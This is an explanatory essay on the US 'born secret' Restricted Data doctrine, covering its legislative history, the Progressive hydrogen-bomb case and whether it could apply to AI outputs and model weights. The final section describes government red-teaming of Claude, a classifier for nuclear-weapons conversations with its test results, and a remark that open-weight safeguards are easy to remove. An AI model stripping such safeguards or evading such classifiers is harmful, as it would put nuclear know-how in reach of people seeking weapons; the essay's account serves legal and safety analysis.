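# "Born secret": nuclear secrecy from the moment of creation as a model for dangerous knowledge in AI and biology

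## How can information be secret from the moment it is created?

In the United States, information about nuclear weapons is secret by law from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has read it, stamped it or learned that it exists. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 established this rule, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept it. The government interprets these laws as applying equally to a designer in a weapons laboratory and a private citizen working from library books. Lawyers and classification officers call such information "born secret" or "born classified", and its statutory name is Restricted Data.

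The rule is an early answer to the general problem of information hazards, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2011. An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Even a correct result from an honest laboratory can be hazardous if it lets someone else do harm.

If secrecy has to wait until an official has evaluated a hazardous discovery made outside government, the finder may publish it first. The Atomic Energy Act addresses this by making nuclear information secret from the moment it is created. Government lawyers defended the Act in 1979 by arguing that this gives the government time to judge a discovery before it gets out. Arvin Quist writes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that no other category of American information works this way, which makes the Act the obvious precedent for anyone who wants to control dangerous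 research in another field. Representative Paul McCloskey was already grouping biological warfare and genetics with nuclear weapons in 1980, as fields where scientific progress might destroy the world, in views he added to a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*.

### From a physicists' agreement to a statute

Nuclear secrecy began with physicists, before any government asked for it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began urging colleagues to hold back their results on fission. Under the plan, authors would submit papers as usual to establish who had found what first, but ask the journals to delay printing them. Most American and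 British physicists in the field were receptive, and so were the editors. But Szilard could not persuade Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, and some Americans saw no need for the plan. It failed that year.

Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940. In April an admiral observing a government committee on uranium suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. By June the physicist Gregory Breit had a committee reviewing fission papers before publication.

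Probably the most important of the withheld papers reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist suggests that the German program might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American figure. He may be right, but withholding it mattered only because the Germans also made a mistake. The lack of publications also revealed the secrecy itself, since a Russian expert noticed how few papers on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

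The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, turned this voluntary restraint into a system of total secrecy. Staff learned only what their tasks required, and even the project's existence was secret. After the war, many prominent scientists wanted basic research freed from secrecy, and Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, introduced on December 20, 1945, was meant to allow this. It distinguished "basic scientific information", which would circulate freely, from "related technical information", which a new commission could restrict. Roughly, the bill would have let scientists publish what can be achieved while the government controlled information about how to achieve it.

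One witness told the Senate committee that scientific knowledge and practical know-how run into one another "in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet espionage in early 1946 made the senators even more cautious. Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned them that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on military information that private persons had discovered on their own. In April the committee gave up the distinction between the two kinds of knowledge and changed the section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The historian Alex Wellerstein calls the new secrecy clause "draconian" in *liminal 1946* (2013), on his blog Restricted Data. The bill became law on August 1, 1946.

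### What the Act covers

The 1946 definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on three subjects: how to make or use atomic weapons, how to produce fissionable material, and how to generate power from it. It excludes only what the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the nuclear program, had decided was safe to publish. The 1954 Act added the "design" of weapons to the list. It also replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", a term meant to include fusion reactor fuel, and "power" with "energy". Under both versions, information about civilian reactors starts out as Restricted Data, just as information about bombs does.

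According to Quist, Restricted Data is unique in two ways. First, information enters the category without any official act. Officials can only remove information from it, which McMahon presented as a limit on their power. Second, the government need not own or control the information. A private person can originate Restricted Data, and the Act then governs what that person may do with it.

Somebody must still judge whether a given fact fits the definition, as Quist concedes in a footnote. In 1998 the Department of Energy, the commission's successor, issued regulations that required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make that judgment personally and in writing for privately generated information. The Secretary first did so in 2001, for information about a laser process for separating isotopes. On a strict reading, the signature only records a status the information had from its creation,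 but in practice it looks much like the official decision that the Act was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What it forbids, and how information gets out

The Act does not forbid anyone to discover Restricted Data. In 1980, Energy Department witnesses told the House Committee on Government Operations that the Act does not forbid mere possession either. The committee concluded that private citizens who suspect they hold such data have no duty to submit it for clearance.

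The main crime is communicating the data, which the U.S. Code covers in a section titled *Communication of Restricted Data*. The section applies to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and the penalty depends on the person's state of mind. Someone who communicates the data intending to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to any foreign nation faces up to life in prison, a fine of up to $100,000, or both. If the person only has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data for either purpose, the maximum is ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both. Acquiring the data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage carries the same penalties as communicating it with that intent. Until 1969 the law also allowed the death penalty.

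People inside the system face a stricter rule, because prosecutors don't have to show that they intended or expected harm. Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, a present or former official, soldier, contractor or licensee commits an offense by knowingly passing data to an unauthorized person if they know or have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data.

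The government can also ask a federal court for an injunction, an order that forbids publication in advance. It did this in 1979 to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. In a 1980 article reprinted by the House Committee on Government Operations, law professor Mary Cheh found no evidence that Congress knew anyone could use the injunction section against a newspaper or magazine.

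Information leaves the category only when officials declassify it or, as the Act allows for some data, move it into another kind of secrecy. Under the 1946 Act, the five commissioners could declassify data only if they found that publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". This test was hard to meet because almost any technical fact might give an adversary some help. The 1954 Act relaxed the test, requiring only that publication pose no "undue risk". The U.S. Code retains that standard in *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, along with a duty to keep the whole category under continuous review. Wellerstein (2022), in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, thinks it unlikely that even a president could declassify Restricted Data by invoking presidential authority.

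### One discovery under three laws

Suppose a chemist with no security clearance or government contract uses published papers to work out a fact about producing special nuclear material. The government has never declassified that fact.

Under the government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the fact is Restricted Data as soon as she discovers it. She may keep her notebook. Sending a draft to a colleague is a crime only if she meets the statute's test of harmful intent or "reason to believe", and Cheh thought the second far too easy to satisfy. If she submits the draft to a journal and the government finds out, it can seek an injunction. If her discovery is useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy, the Act, as the House committee described it in 1980, requires her either to apply for a patent or to send the Energy Department a complete description within six months.

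Ordinary classification would not cover the chemist's discovery. That system rests on presidential orders, and information becomes secret under it only when an authorized official decides that it should. President Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying the product of private research unless it drew on secrets the researcher had already seen or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. If the chemist had discovered something about submarines instead of uranium, she could have published it under that order.

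The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 would apply only if she sought a patent. The Patent Office shows applications of possible military interest to the defense agencies, and also to the Energy Department if they concern atomic energy. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must order her to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. About 3,500 such orders were in force in 1980. The Energy Department sponsored 76 of them on privately owned applications, and its orders of that kind lasted eleven years on average. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Most inventors can avoid this by publishing instead of seeking a patent, but the six-month reporting duty makes that much harder for a nuclear inventor.

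### Did Congress intend it?

People have disputed almost from the start whether Congress meant the Act to reach someone like the chemist. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, found in his official account for the House Committee on Government Operations that the commission relied on the born-classified idea throughout its existence, from 1946 to 1975, but almost never used the words. According to Hewlett, the idea grew out of the war. All the information in question was already secret by 1946, and the definition of Restricted Data reflected this.

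Doubts about whether the law covered private research arose within a year. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the commission there was "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover all atomic development, whether or not the government sponsored it. He also admitted difficulties with this reading, and suggested that amending the law to add the words "whatever the source of origin" would remove them. The commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which did nothing.

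The question became pressing in 1960, when American companies grew interested in the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium. The commission's staff later drafted a regulation for what they called "Private Restricted Data". In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, objected that controlling private discoveries would have been a drastic step, and that he would have expected Congress to mention it where the Act explains its other domestic controls. Franklin Parks, replying for the commission, granted that the argument had "substantial merit" but appealed to the mood of 1945 and 1946, when protecting the secret of the bomb took priority over nearly everything else. The New York City Bar Association judged the commission's case "fragile support" for so large a limit on private rights. In 1969, after five years of drafting, the commission dropped the regulation. It went back to negotiating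 contracts that involved no payment but bound companies to its rules.

Cheh sided with the doubters, reading the legislative history as evidence that Congress thought of Restricted Data as something people obtain from the government. Wellerstein puts more weight on the wording. In *About the blog*, on his Restricted Data site, he points out that the Act says "all data" rather than "all data created by the government", and he calls the choice deliberate. Yet his 2021 history of nuclear secrecy suggests that the drafters did not foresee how later officials would use the phrase. These views can be reconciled, since the government had created almost all the nuclear data that existed in 1946. Patterson's warning about private discoveries is the best evidence that the senators had outsiders in mind, but it is only one witness's remark. The Act's text supports the "born secret" reading better than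 the record of the debates does.

In the meantime, the commission declassified slowly, and scientists could not always tell what they were free to publish. In a 1948 book on the Act, James Newman and Byron Miller urged the commission to list in detail what was not restricted, to end "the intolerable fear" that every published finding was a violation. That August the commission opened mathematics, instrumentation, and all physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements, but it kept work on uranium, plutonium and reactors closed.

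Officials later made one exception to secrecy from birth. Isotope separation, which sorts the atoms of an element by mass, is used to enrich uranium but can also be ordinary science. Under procedures dating from 1967 and 1972, which Quist described as still current around 2002, research on methods other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge may proceed in the open until it shows a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of special nuclear material, at which point it becomes secret. The exception spares a great deal of harmless work from secrecy, but someone has to notice when the research reaches that threshold, and by then the researchers may have published most of the steps leading to it.

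### Why the rule was workable in 1946

The Act did not stop espionage, which had begun before it passed. But for more than a decade the commission could administer the "born secret" rule without much conflict with private researchers. No one at the time set out the conditions that made this possible, but the history suggests four.

Nearly all American nuclear research had taken place inside the Manhattan Project and then moved to the commission's laboratories and contractors, so a rule covering "all data" applied mostly to papers already in government safes.

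Congress could also distinguish atomic energy from other subjects in a single sentence, even though the senators failed to separate science from technique within it. A physicist in 1946 would usually have known whether a piece of work concerned atomic energy.

Knowledge alone was also not enough to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said in November 1945 that the project's hardest task had been obtaining the uranium or plutonium, not building the weapon. The 1946 Act gave the government ownership of essentially all such material in the country, so someone who learned a leaked secret would still have had great difficulty getting the material to use it.

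Few outsiders could repeat the work. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* describes how officials decided in 1945 what to include in the government's public account of the bomb. One ground for releasing a fact was that fifteen scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. Such a group could not have reproduced much of the project, though the scientists who reviewed documents for release warned in August 1946 that "the facts of nature" could not stay secret for long. By 1960 private companies in Western Europe had done much of the research that made the gas centrifuge attractive, and the Atomic Energy Commission could not exclude American firms from the field without losing the business to their competitors.

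## Can the law silence people who work the secret out for themselves?

While companies were seeking access to the gas centrifuge, the government's own weapon designers began to ask whether outsiders could design a bomb. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, gave the problem to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew little about nuclear weapons. They were to produce a "credible" design with a militarily significant yield, using only published literature and unclassified computing help. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because officials were worried about which country would be the next, or "Nth", to build a bomb.

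According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, the work took three years, though the laboratory had planned for one. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The committee that oversaw them accepted only written messages, so that its members' reactions could not reveal to the physicists that they were on the right track. The experiment ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of the design, and Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing the CIA, the State Department and other agencies.

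Officials treated the experiment as a success. James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the report, described it that way to audiences, and Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had privately compared the likely explosion to Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is doubtful. Two Livermore reviewers wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed "unwarranted", though censors have removed most of the rest of their critique. Wellerstein guesses that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. A State Department notice that the Archive has since published calls the design "workable", but this is weak support for the laboratory's view because the notice's author was repeating what the laboratory had told him.

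Three physicists working from libraries did at least produce a design that professionals took seriously. Frank didn't think just any three could have done it, since these were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. They also had only a paper design, and by the report's estimate, most of the cost of a real weapon would be in producing the plutonium.

The physicists had security clearances, and the law treated whatever they designed as born classified, even though all their sources were public. When the Energy Department later released the report, its reviewers deleted the bibliography, so the list of useful publications is secret even though the publications themselves are still in libraries.

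In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a junior at Princeton working without a laboratory's backing, wrote a paper on atomic bomb design using declassified documents, books and phone calls to companies. He wanted to show that the government had to guard plutonium better because secrecy about design no longer protected anyone. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him no classified information, awarded him an A and took the paper out of circulation. Dyson later wrote that the design was far too sketchy for anyone to ask whether it would explode, but he was frightened by how quickly a twenty-year-old had gathered the information.

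Accounts disagree about whether the government classified the paper. Time magazine reported that it "had to be classified by the Federal Government", but the other evidence is against this. Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton's alumni magazine, describes the grade, the publicity and the French and Pakistani requests for copies, but no seizure or classification. In *'Born Classified'* (1979), the lawyer James Goodale offered the paper as an example of something the government could have suppressed under its reading of the Act, which would be odd if the government had already suppressed it. The FBI became involved only because Phillips contacted it after someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the paper. Dyson seems to have been the only person who withheld the paper.

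### The government sues a magazine

Three years later the government did go to court, over an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken five college courses in physics and chemistry, spent six months on the article for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly. He read published sources and, with the Energy Department's permission, visited weapons plants and interviewed employees. He had no clearance and had never had access to classified documents, though someone may have let a secret slip in conversation. He and his editors believed that secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons and protected very little.

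On February 27, 1979, the department received the manuscript from the managing editor, Samuel Day, who asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data. They asked the magazine not to publish and offered to help rewrite the secret passages, as the trial judge, Robert Warren, found in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). On March 7 the magazine's lawyer answered that it would publish unless a court promptly stopped it. The government sued the next day. On March 9 Warren issued a temporary restraining order, remarking that he would think "long and hard" before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then dictator of Uganda.

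An order like this is a prior restraint, which forbids speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court left room for a few wartime exceptions, such as for the sailing dates of troop ships. The government sought a broader exception in 1971, when it asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. The justices in the majority gave different reasons, but lawyers usually quote Justice Potter Stewart's standard, which would allow a restraint only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

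Warren heard lawyers' arguments but no witnesses, so the evidence was sworn statements. For the government, the secretaries of state and defense swore that publication would help spread thermonuclear weapons. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime bomb, swore that the manuscript described the weapon's essential design and that he did not believe scientists outside the government programs knew it. For the magazine, Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory swore that any competent physicist could derive the article's contents from an encyclopedia entry by Edward Teller, one of the weapon's inventors. Postol and three co-authors later recounted the case in *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). Ray Kidder also disputed the government's claims, and had inside knowledge as a weapon designer at Livermore.

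The most important statements were secret, and Warren considered them in closed session. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what they had read and heard. Warren thought about appointing a panel of experts to advise him but decided it would "merely proliferate the opinions of experts".

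Warren tried once to avoid a ruling. On March 26, at the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, he offered the parties a mediation panel of two weapons scientists, two representatives of the press, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair, who would try to agree on which passages to cut. The federation had warned that the same conflict could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The parties did not agree to mediation, and Warren issued a preliminary injunction that day. By his own account, it was the first prior restraint of its kind in the country's history.

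### How Warren justified the injunction

Warren began with three differences from the Pentagon Papers case. The Papers were a history of events three to twenty years old, whereas the hydrogen bomb was a current weapon. He also wrote that the government had given no cogent reason in 1971 why publication would affect national security, beyond some embarrassment. This is unfair to the earlier case. Justice Stewart had accepted that publication would probably harm the national interest, but voted against the restraint because the harm was not certain or immediate enough. The third difference, which Warren called "most vital", was that Congress had passed a specific statute forbidding people to communicate Restricted Data and allowing courts to stop them.

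The statute helps the government only if "communicate" includes publishing. Warren said in one sentence that it did. Goodale, who was also an executive of the New York Times Company, had argued the opposite a few days earlier. In 1971 the government had relied on the word "communicate" in the Espionage Act, but the trial judge held that it did not cover publication, because Congress wrote "publish" elsewhere in that law when it meant publishing. Goodale thought the drafters of the Atomic Energy Act had probably copied the Espionage Act's language. He admitted that he had not researched the Atomic Energy Act's history and that, unlike the Espionage Act, it has a section on injunctions. But an injunction section covers only the crimes it is meant to prevent, so Warren needed to explain more fully why "communicate" includes publishing.

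Warren was almost as brief about the defendants' state of mind, which the Act judges by its "reason to believe" test. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, had sworn that he was "totally convinced" publication would benefit the country. Warren still found that the defendants had reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, so an honest belief to the contrary was evidently no defence. He did not explain what gave them that reason, though his findings record that officials warned the editors on March 1 and March 2 that publication would cause these harms. If those warnings were enough, the government could meet the requirement in any case by warning the author before publication.

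The magazine's best argument was that the information was already public, since any diligent person could find it, and that other countries had it or could get it. The government replied that the article was dangerous even if the individual facts had been published, because Morland had explained certain concepts together for the first time. Warren largely accepted this. He wrote that even where the pieces were public, Morland had needed the skill to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions. He gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph that other readers of *Life* magazine had seen without learning anything of the kind.

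Warren didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But it might save a medium-sized country from wasting time on approaches that don't work. French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked an idea about chain reactions that later seemed elementary, and about a year passed before any nuclear physicist noticed. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb twenty-six years after the first American explosion, which suggested to Warren that the information could not be as easy to find as the defence claimed.

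Goodale objected that every invention is "a combination of facts in the public domain". If combining public facts can make a secret, the government can censor original thought about atomic weapons simply because it is original. He also argued that if a magazine writer could work out the secret, plenty of people elsewhere could too. Warren conceded that other countries might eventually succeed, but replied that with such weapons a delay is valuable in itself. The first objection is harder to answer, but Warren didn't quite have to, because he also found that the article contained vital concepts that had never been public. His ruling therefore doesn't establish that a person can create a secret from published facts alone.

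Finally, he compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the magazine "will seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", he wrote, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". A bad law or ruling can be reversed later, but deaths cannot. He called this the "disparity of risk". He added that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details.

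This comparison leaves out how likely each mistake is to lead to the harm. The infringement of free speech was certain, while the annihilation depended on some country reading the article, building the weapon sooner than it otherwise would have, and then using it. The government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of proliferation, and Warren found that the article "could" speed up another country's work. He wrote that the "likelihood" of direct, immediate and irreparable injury would justify an injunction even without the statute, whereas Stewart had used the word "surely". If likelihood is enough, almost any restraint becomes defensible once the imagined disaster is large enough.

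### What he decided about "born classified"

The government's lawyers had argued the doctrine openly. In a brief that Goodale quotes, they said that Morland's article might be his "original work product" but would still be secret Restricted Data. Warren held that the relevant sections of the Act applied to the defendants and were neither vague nor overbroad, and that publishing the article would probably violate them. His ruling assumes that a private person without access to secrets can hold Restricted Data, though he never used the phrase "born classified" or "classified at birth". He did not examine whether Congress had intended the Act to cover such a person, or discuss the doubts that government lawyers had raised in the 1960s.

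Warren also did not have to decide the hardest version of the question, which is whether the law could silence a chemist who finds something no official has ever seen. Morland had not discovered anything new to the government, which had known how its own hydrogen bombs worked since the 1950s. Warren could write that the Restricted Data in the article "remains classified" because officials had long treated the same information as secret.

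The ruling also did not settle the case against Morland himself, because a preliminary injunction only preserves the status quo until trial. To grant one, Warren had to find that the government was reasonably likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and to weigh the public interest and the possible harm to each side. No one stood trial for a crime, and Warren never reached a final judgment.

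### How the secret got out

While the injunction was in force, Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found two government reports on thermonuclear weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified them by mistake, and they had been available for several years. The government agreed that one of them contained the concepts it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

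In a second opinion under the same title, dated June 15, Warren refused. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports, but he ruled that the government's mistake did not put them in the public domain. He also discounted newspaper and magazine articles on the subject because they were speculative and none covered everything Morland did. Warren relied on a 1975 appeals court decision, *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby*, under which classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure. That case concerned a book by a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, while Morland had signed nothing. In *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, Richard Parker writes that the government classified Warren's response and did not let the defendants read it.

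The passage Warren quoted from the Knopf decision also explains what was going wrong with the lawsuit. The appeals court had said that readers discount a reporter's guess but believe an official in a position to know. Before March 1979, Morland's article was a guess by a man who had taken five science courses. By suing, and by filing statements from cabinet secretaries and weapons scientists, the government publicly confirmed that he was substantially right. Scientists at Argonne made this complaint in a letter to Senator John Glenn in April. The Energy Department classified their letter, and a student newspaper in Berkeley, *The Daily Californian*, printed it in June despite a court order.

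Charles Hansen, a California programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote to Senator Charles Percy. His letter of August 27 described what he had worked out from public sources, including a design of his own. He had not seen Morland's article. He had earlier run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified. The department declared his letter secret and obtained an order against *The Daily Californian*, but another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it on September 16. The government then asked the courts to dismiss its cases as moot, meaning a ruling could no longer make a difference.

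The Seventh Circuit's decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, consists of the word "dismissed". *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. A month later Morland printed corrections, drawing partly on the Los Alamos reports and Hansen's letter, which made the final version better than the one the government had sued to stop. The injunction had delayed him by about six months. The rapid spread that officials feared did not follow, and people still dispute whether even one more country has built a hydrogen bomb since 1979.

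Despite this outcome, secrecy may sometimes work against independent discovery. In 1950 *Scientific American* changed an article by Bethe and burned 3,000 printed copies at the Atomic Energy Commission's request, without a public fight like the one in 1979. A quiet request can work if the author agrees and few others know about the article. Suing an unwilling author reveals that there is something worth finding, and the government then has to stop everyone who goes looking.

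The case has less legal force than its fame suggests. Warren's preliminary order came from a district court, so it does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive, and no appeals court ruled on whether it was correct. Parker nonetheless writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone for alleged violations during the affair, which removed the chance of a ruling in a criminal trial. Committees in both houses of Congress held hearings on the doctrine, but Congress did not change the Act. No later court appears to have decided whether the Act can constitutionally silence a private person who works out Restricted Data alone. Many large news organizations remained reluctant to publish anything that would force a court to decide.

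## Does the nuclear rule reach AI models, and could AI research be classified the same way?

Howard Morland took six months to combine public facts into an article that the government considered secret. An AI model trained on the same literature might combine them in one reply to a user. No court appears to have decided whether the Atomic Energy Act covers that reply. A separate question is whether Congress could make AI research itself secret. The Act doesn't do that now, because a better AI training method isn't nuclear information, however dangerous it may be.

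### The argument that a model can be "born secret"

Two Princeton researchers, Zhang and Henderson, argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Act may already reach AI models. Its definition of Restricted Data covers nuclear information regardless of who produced it or how. They reason that if a model outputs instructions for building a nuclear bomb, it "may well be communicating restricted data". They see "a high chance" of liability even if the model assembled the instructions from public sources, because the government argued in 1979 that bringing published concepts together could be dangerous.

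The wording of the offense supports part of this. The text on GovInfo, the government's publications site, applies to anyone with "access to" or "control over" a document, a model or "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". The drafters presumably meant physical models, but the last phrase is broad enough to cover text on a screen, and probably a file of numbers. The offense applies only to persons, though, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company running the model communicated the data. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to AI regulation, expect courts to treat a model's output as the user's own amplified speech. On that view, users who get a secret from a chatbot have communicated it only to themselves, though the government would answer that the company sent them the text.

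Another obstacle is an Energy Department rule in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, that requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to sign for any privately generated Restricted Data. CustomsMobile's *§ 1045.90* reproduces a companion rule requiring a public notice, which may leave out all the details. These rules suggest that a model's novel output has no enforceable status until a senior official signs for it. A government lawyer could reply that a regulation cannot narrow a definition Congress wrote, and that the Secretary has nothing to sign when a model reproduces a secret the government already holds, as Morland's article did.

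Zhang and Henderson extend the argument to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If people can retrieve nuclear secrets from one, the weights that hold the information may be "born secret" from the moment training encoded it. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, where filters can block dangerous answers, so perhaps only its outputs would be secret.

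This distinction makes sense as policy but fits the statute poorly. Information is Restricted Data because of its subject, which a filter doesn't change. If an open model's weights incorporate a secret, so do identical weights on a company's server. Filtering affects whether the company communicates the secret, which is a different element of the offense. It's also unclear how anyone would identify the secret weights, since even specialists largely don't understand how models work inside. And a model may not store a secret but derive it when prompted, as a competent physicist might. The Act covers "data", not the ability to produce it. Zhang and Henderson recognize this difficulty in systems that do scientific research on their own, and leave open when such a system's synthesis becomes classified.

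The offense also depends on the company's state of mind, and Zhang and Henderson find evidence of knowledge in developers' own warnings. The AI company Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that "we are now substantially closer" to real risks in areas that include nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson add that Judge Warren assumed the magazine had the required reason to believe once the government had shown that the article might do harm. But the clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 2274*, requires reason to believe that "such data will be utilized" for harm. A forecast that some future model might be dangerous isn't about any particular data, whereas in 1979 officials who had read the article warned the editors about it specifically. Treating general warnings as proof of the required state of mind would also penalize companies that test for danger and publish the results.

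An AI company with a federal contract might face more legal risk than one without, because the stricter disclosure offense, as published on GovInfo, also covers contractors and their employees.

The precedents for this are weak. Zhang and Henderson concede that Warren's order isn't binding, and their other example, the supposed classification of John Aristotle Phillips's student paper, probably never happened. Prosecutors also tend to avoid the Act even in clear cases. Mark and Scher cite Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the government charged with espionage in 2008 rather than under the Act, although the documents he passed to Israel included Restricted Data.

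Zhang and Henderson also warn that the Act could override state laws on AI. They write that it has no clause preserving state authority, so courts might hold that Congress reserved all regulation of nuclear information for the federal government. Their example is California's SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if their models contributed to mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 after the legislature passed it, so no court will test their argument on it. Even if they are right, federal law would displace only the nuclear parts of such a bill, and a state could reply that it was regulating liability for deaths, not the communication of secrets.

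### From training to release

Suppose an American company with no clearances and no government contracts trains a model on public books, papers and web pages. A clever reader could combine these texts to work out a fact about nuclear weapons that the government has never declassified.

Training the model breaks no law. The texts are public, the Act doesn't forbid discovering or possessing the data, and the company lacks the harmful intent that would make acquiring it a crime.

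After training, the fact may be in the weights. If it is, it counts as Restricted Data on the government's reading, even though nobody at the company knows it is there. The company can legally keep the weights, but sending a copy to a cloud provider or business partner looks like transmitting the data. The company's main protection is that it had no reason to expect harm.

Then a user asks the right question and the model answers. This resembles publishing an article, except that the audience is one person and the company hasn't read what it sent. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that the company had reason to believe this user would harm the country. That could change if the Energy Department wrote to the company about the answer and the model kept giving it. Such a letter, like the officials' warnings to the editors in 1979, might show that the company had reason to expect harm.

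Releasing the weights carries the most legal risk because it gives the fact to everyone at once, including foreign governments, and can't be undone. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a March 2025 podcast transcript from Metacast, that the safeguards in open-weight models are "pretty easy to remove". The government could seek an injunction before the release, as it did in 1979, and might have a stronger constitutional argument than it had against the magazine. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because they are instructions to a machine and people don't use them to express ideas to one another. Courts haven't settled this. An injunction also wouldn't stop developers abroad, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights.

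### Filtering secrets without revealing them

A developer has to know what the secrets are to keep them out of its model's answers, and a company without clearances doesn't know. Its staff can't tell whether an alarming answer is correct, long published or nonsense. Asking the government is awkward because an official who marks an answer as secret confirms that it is correct, much as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* confirmed what Morland had worked out. The GPO (2013) edition of the Energy Department's rules includes a "no comment policy" for people with authorized access to Restricted Data.

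Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, found a partial solution. They began working together in April 2024, and for a year the agency's staff tested Anthropic's model, Claude, in a secure environment by trying to make it misbehave. The agency then listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development instead of energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic, which used them to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported the result on August 21, 2025.

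The agency had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy, so neither could show the other its real material. Instead, they tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

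Those figures are consistent with each other only if nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. In a test of about 300, that leaves around 80 harmless prompts, and zero false alarms in 80 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of three or four percent. Harmful nuclear requests are rare among real users, so even a one percent rate could mean that most alarms were false.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as being about current events. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

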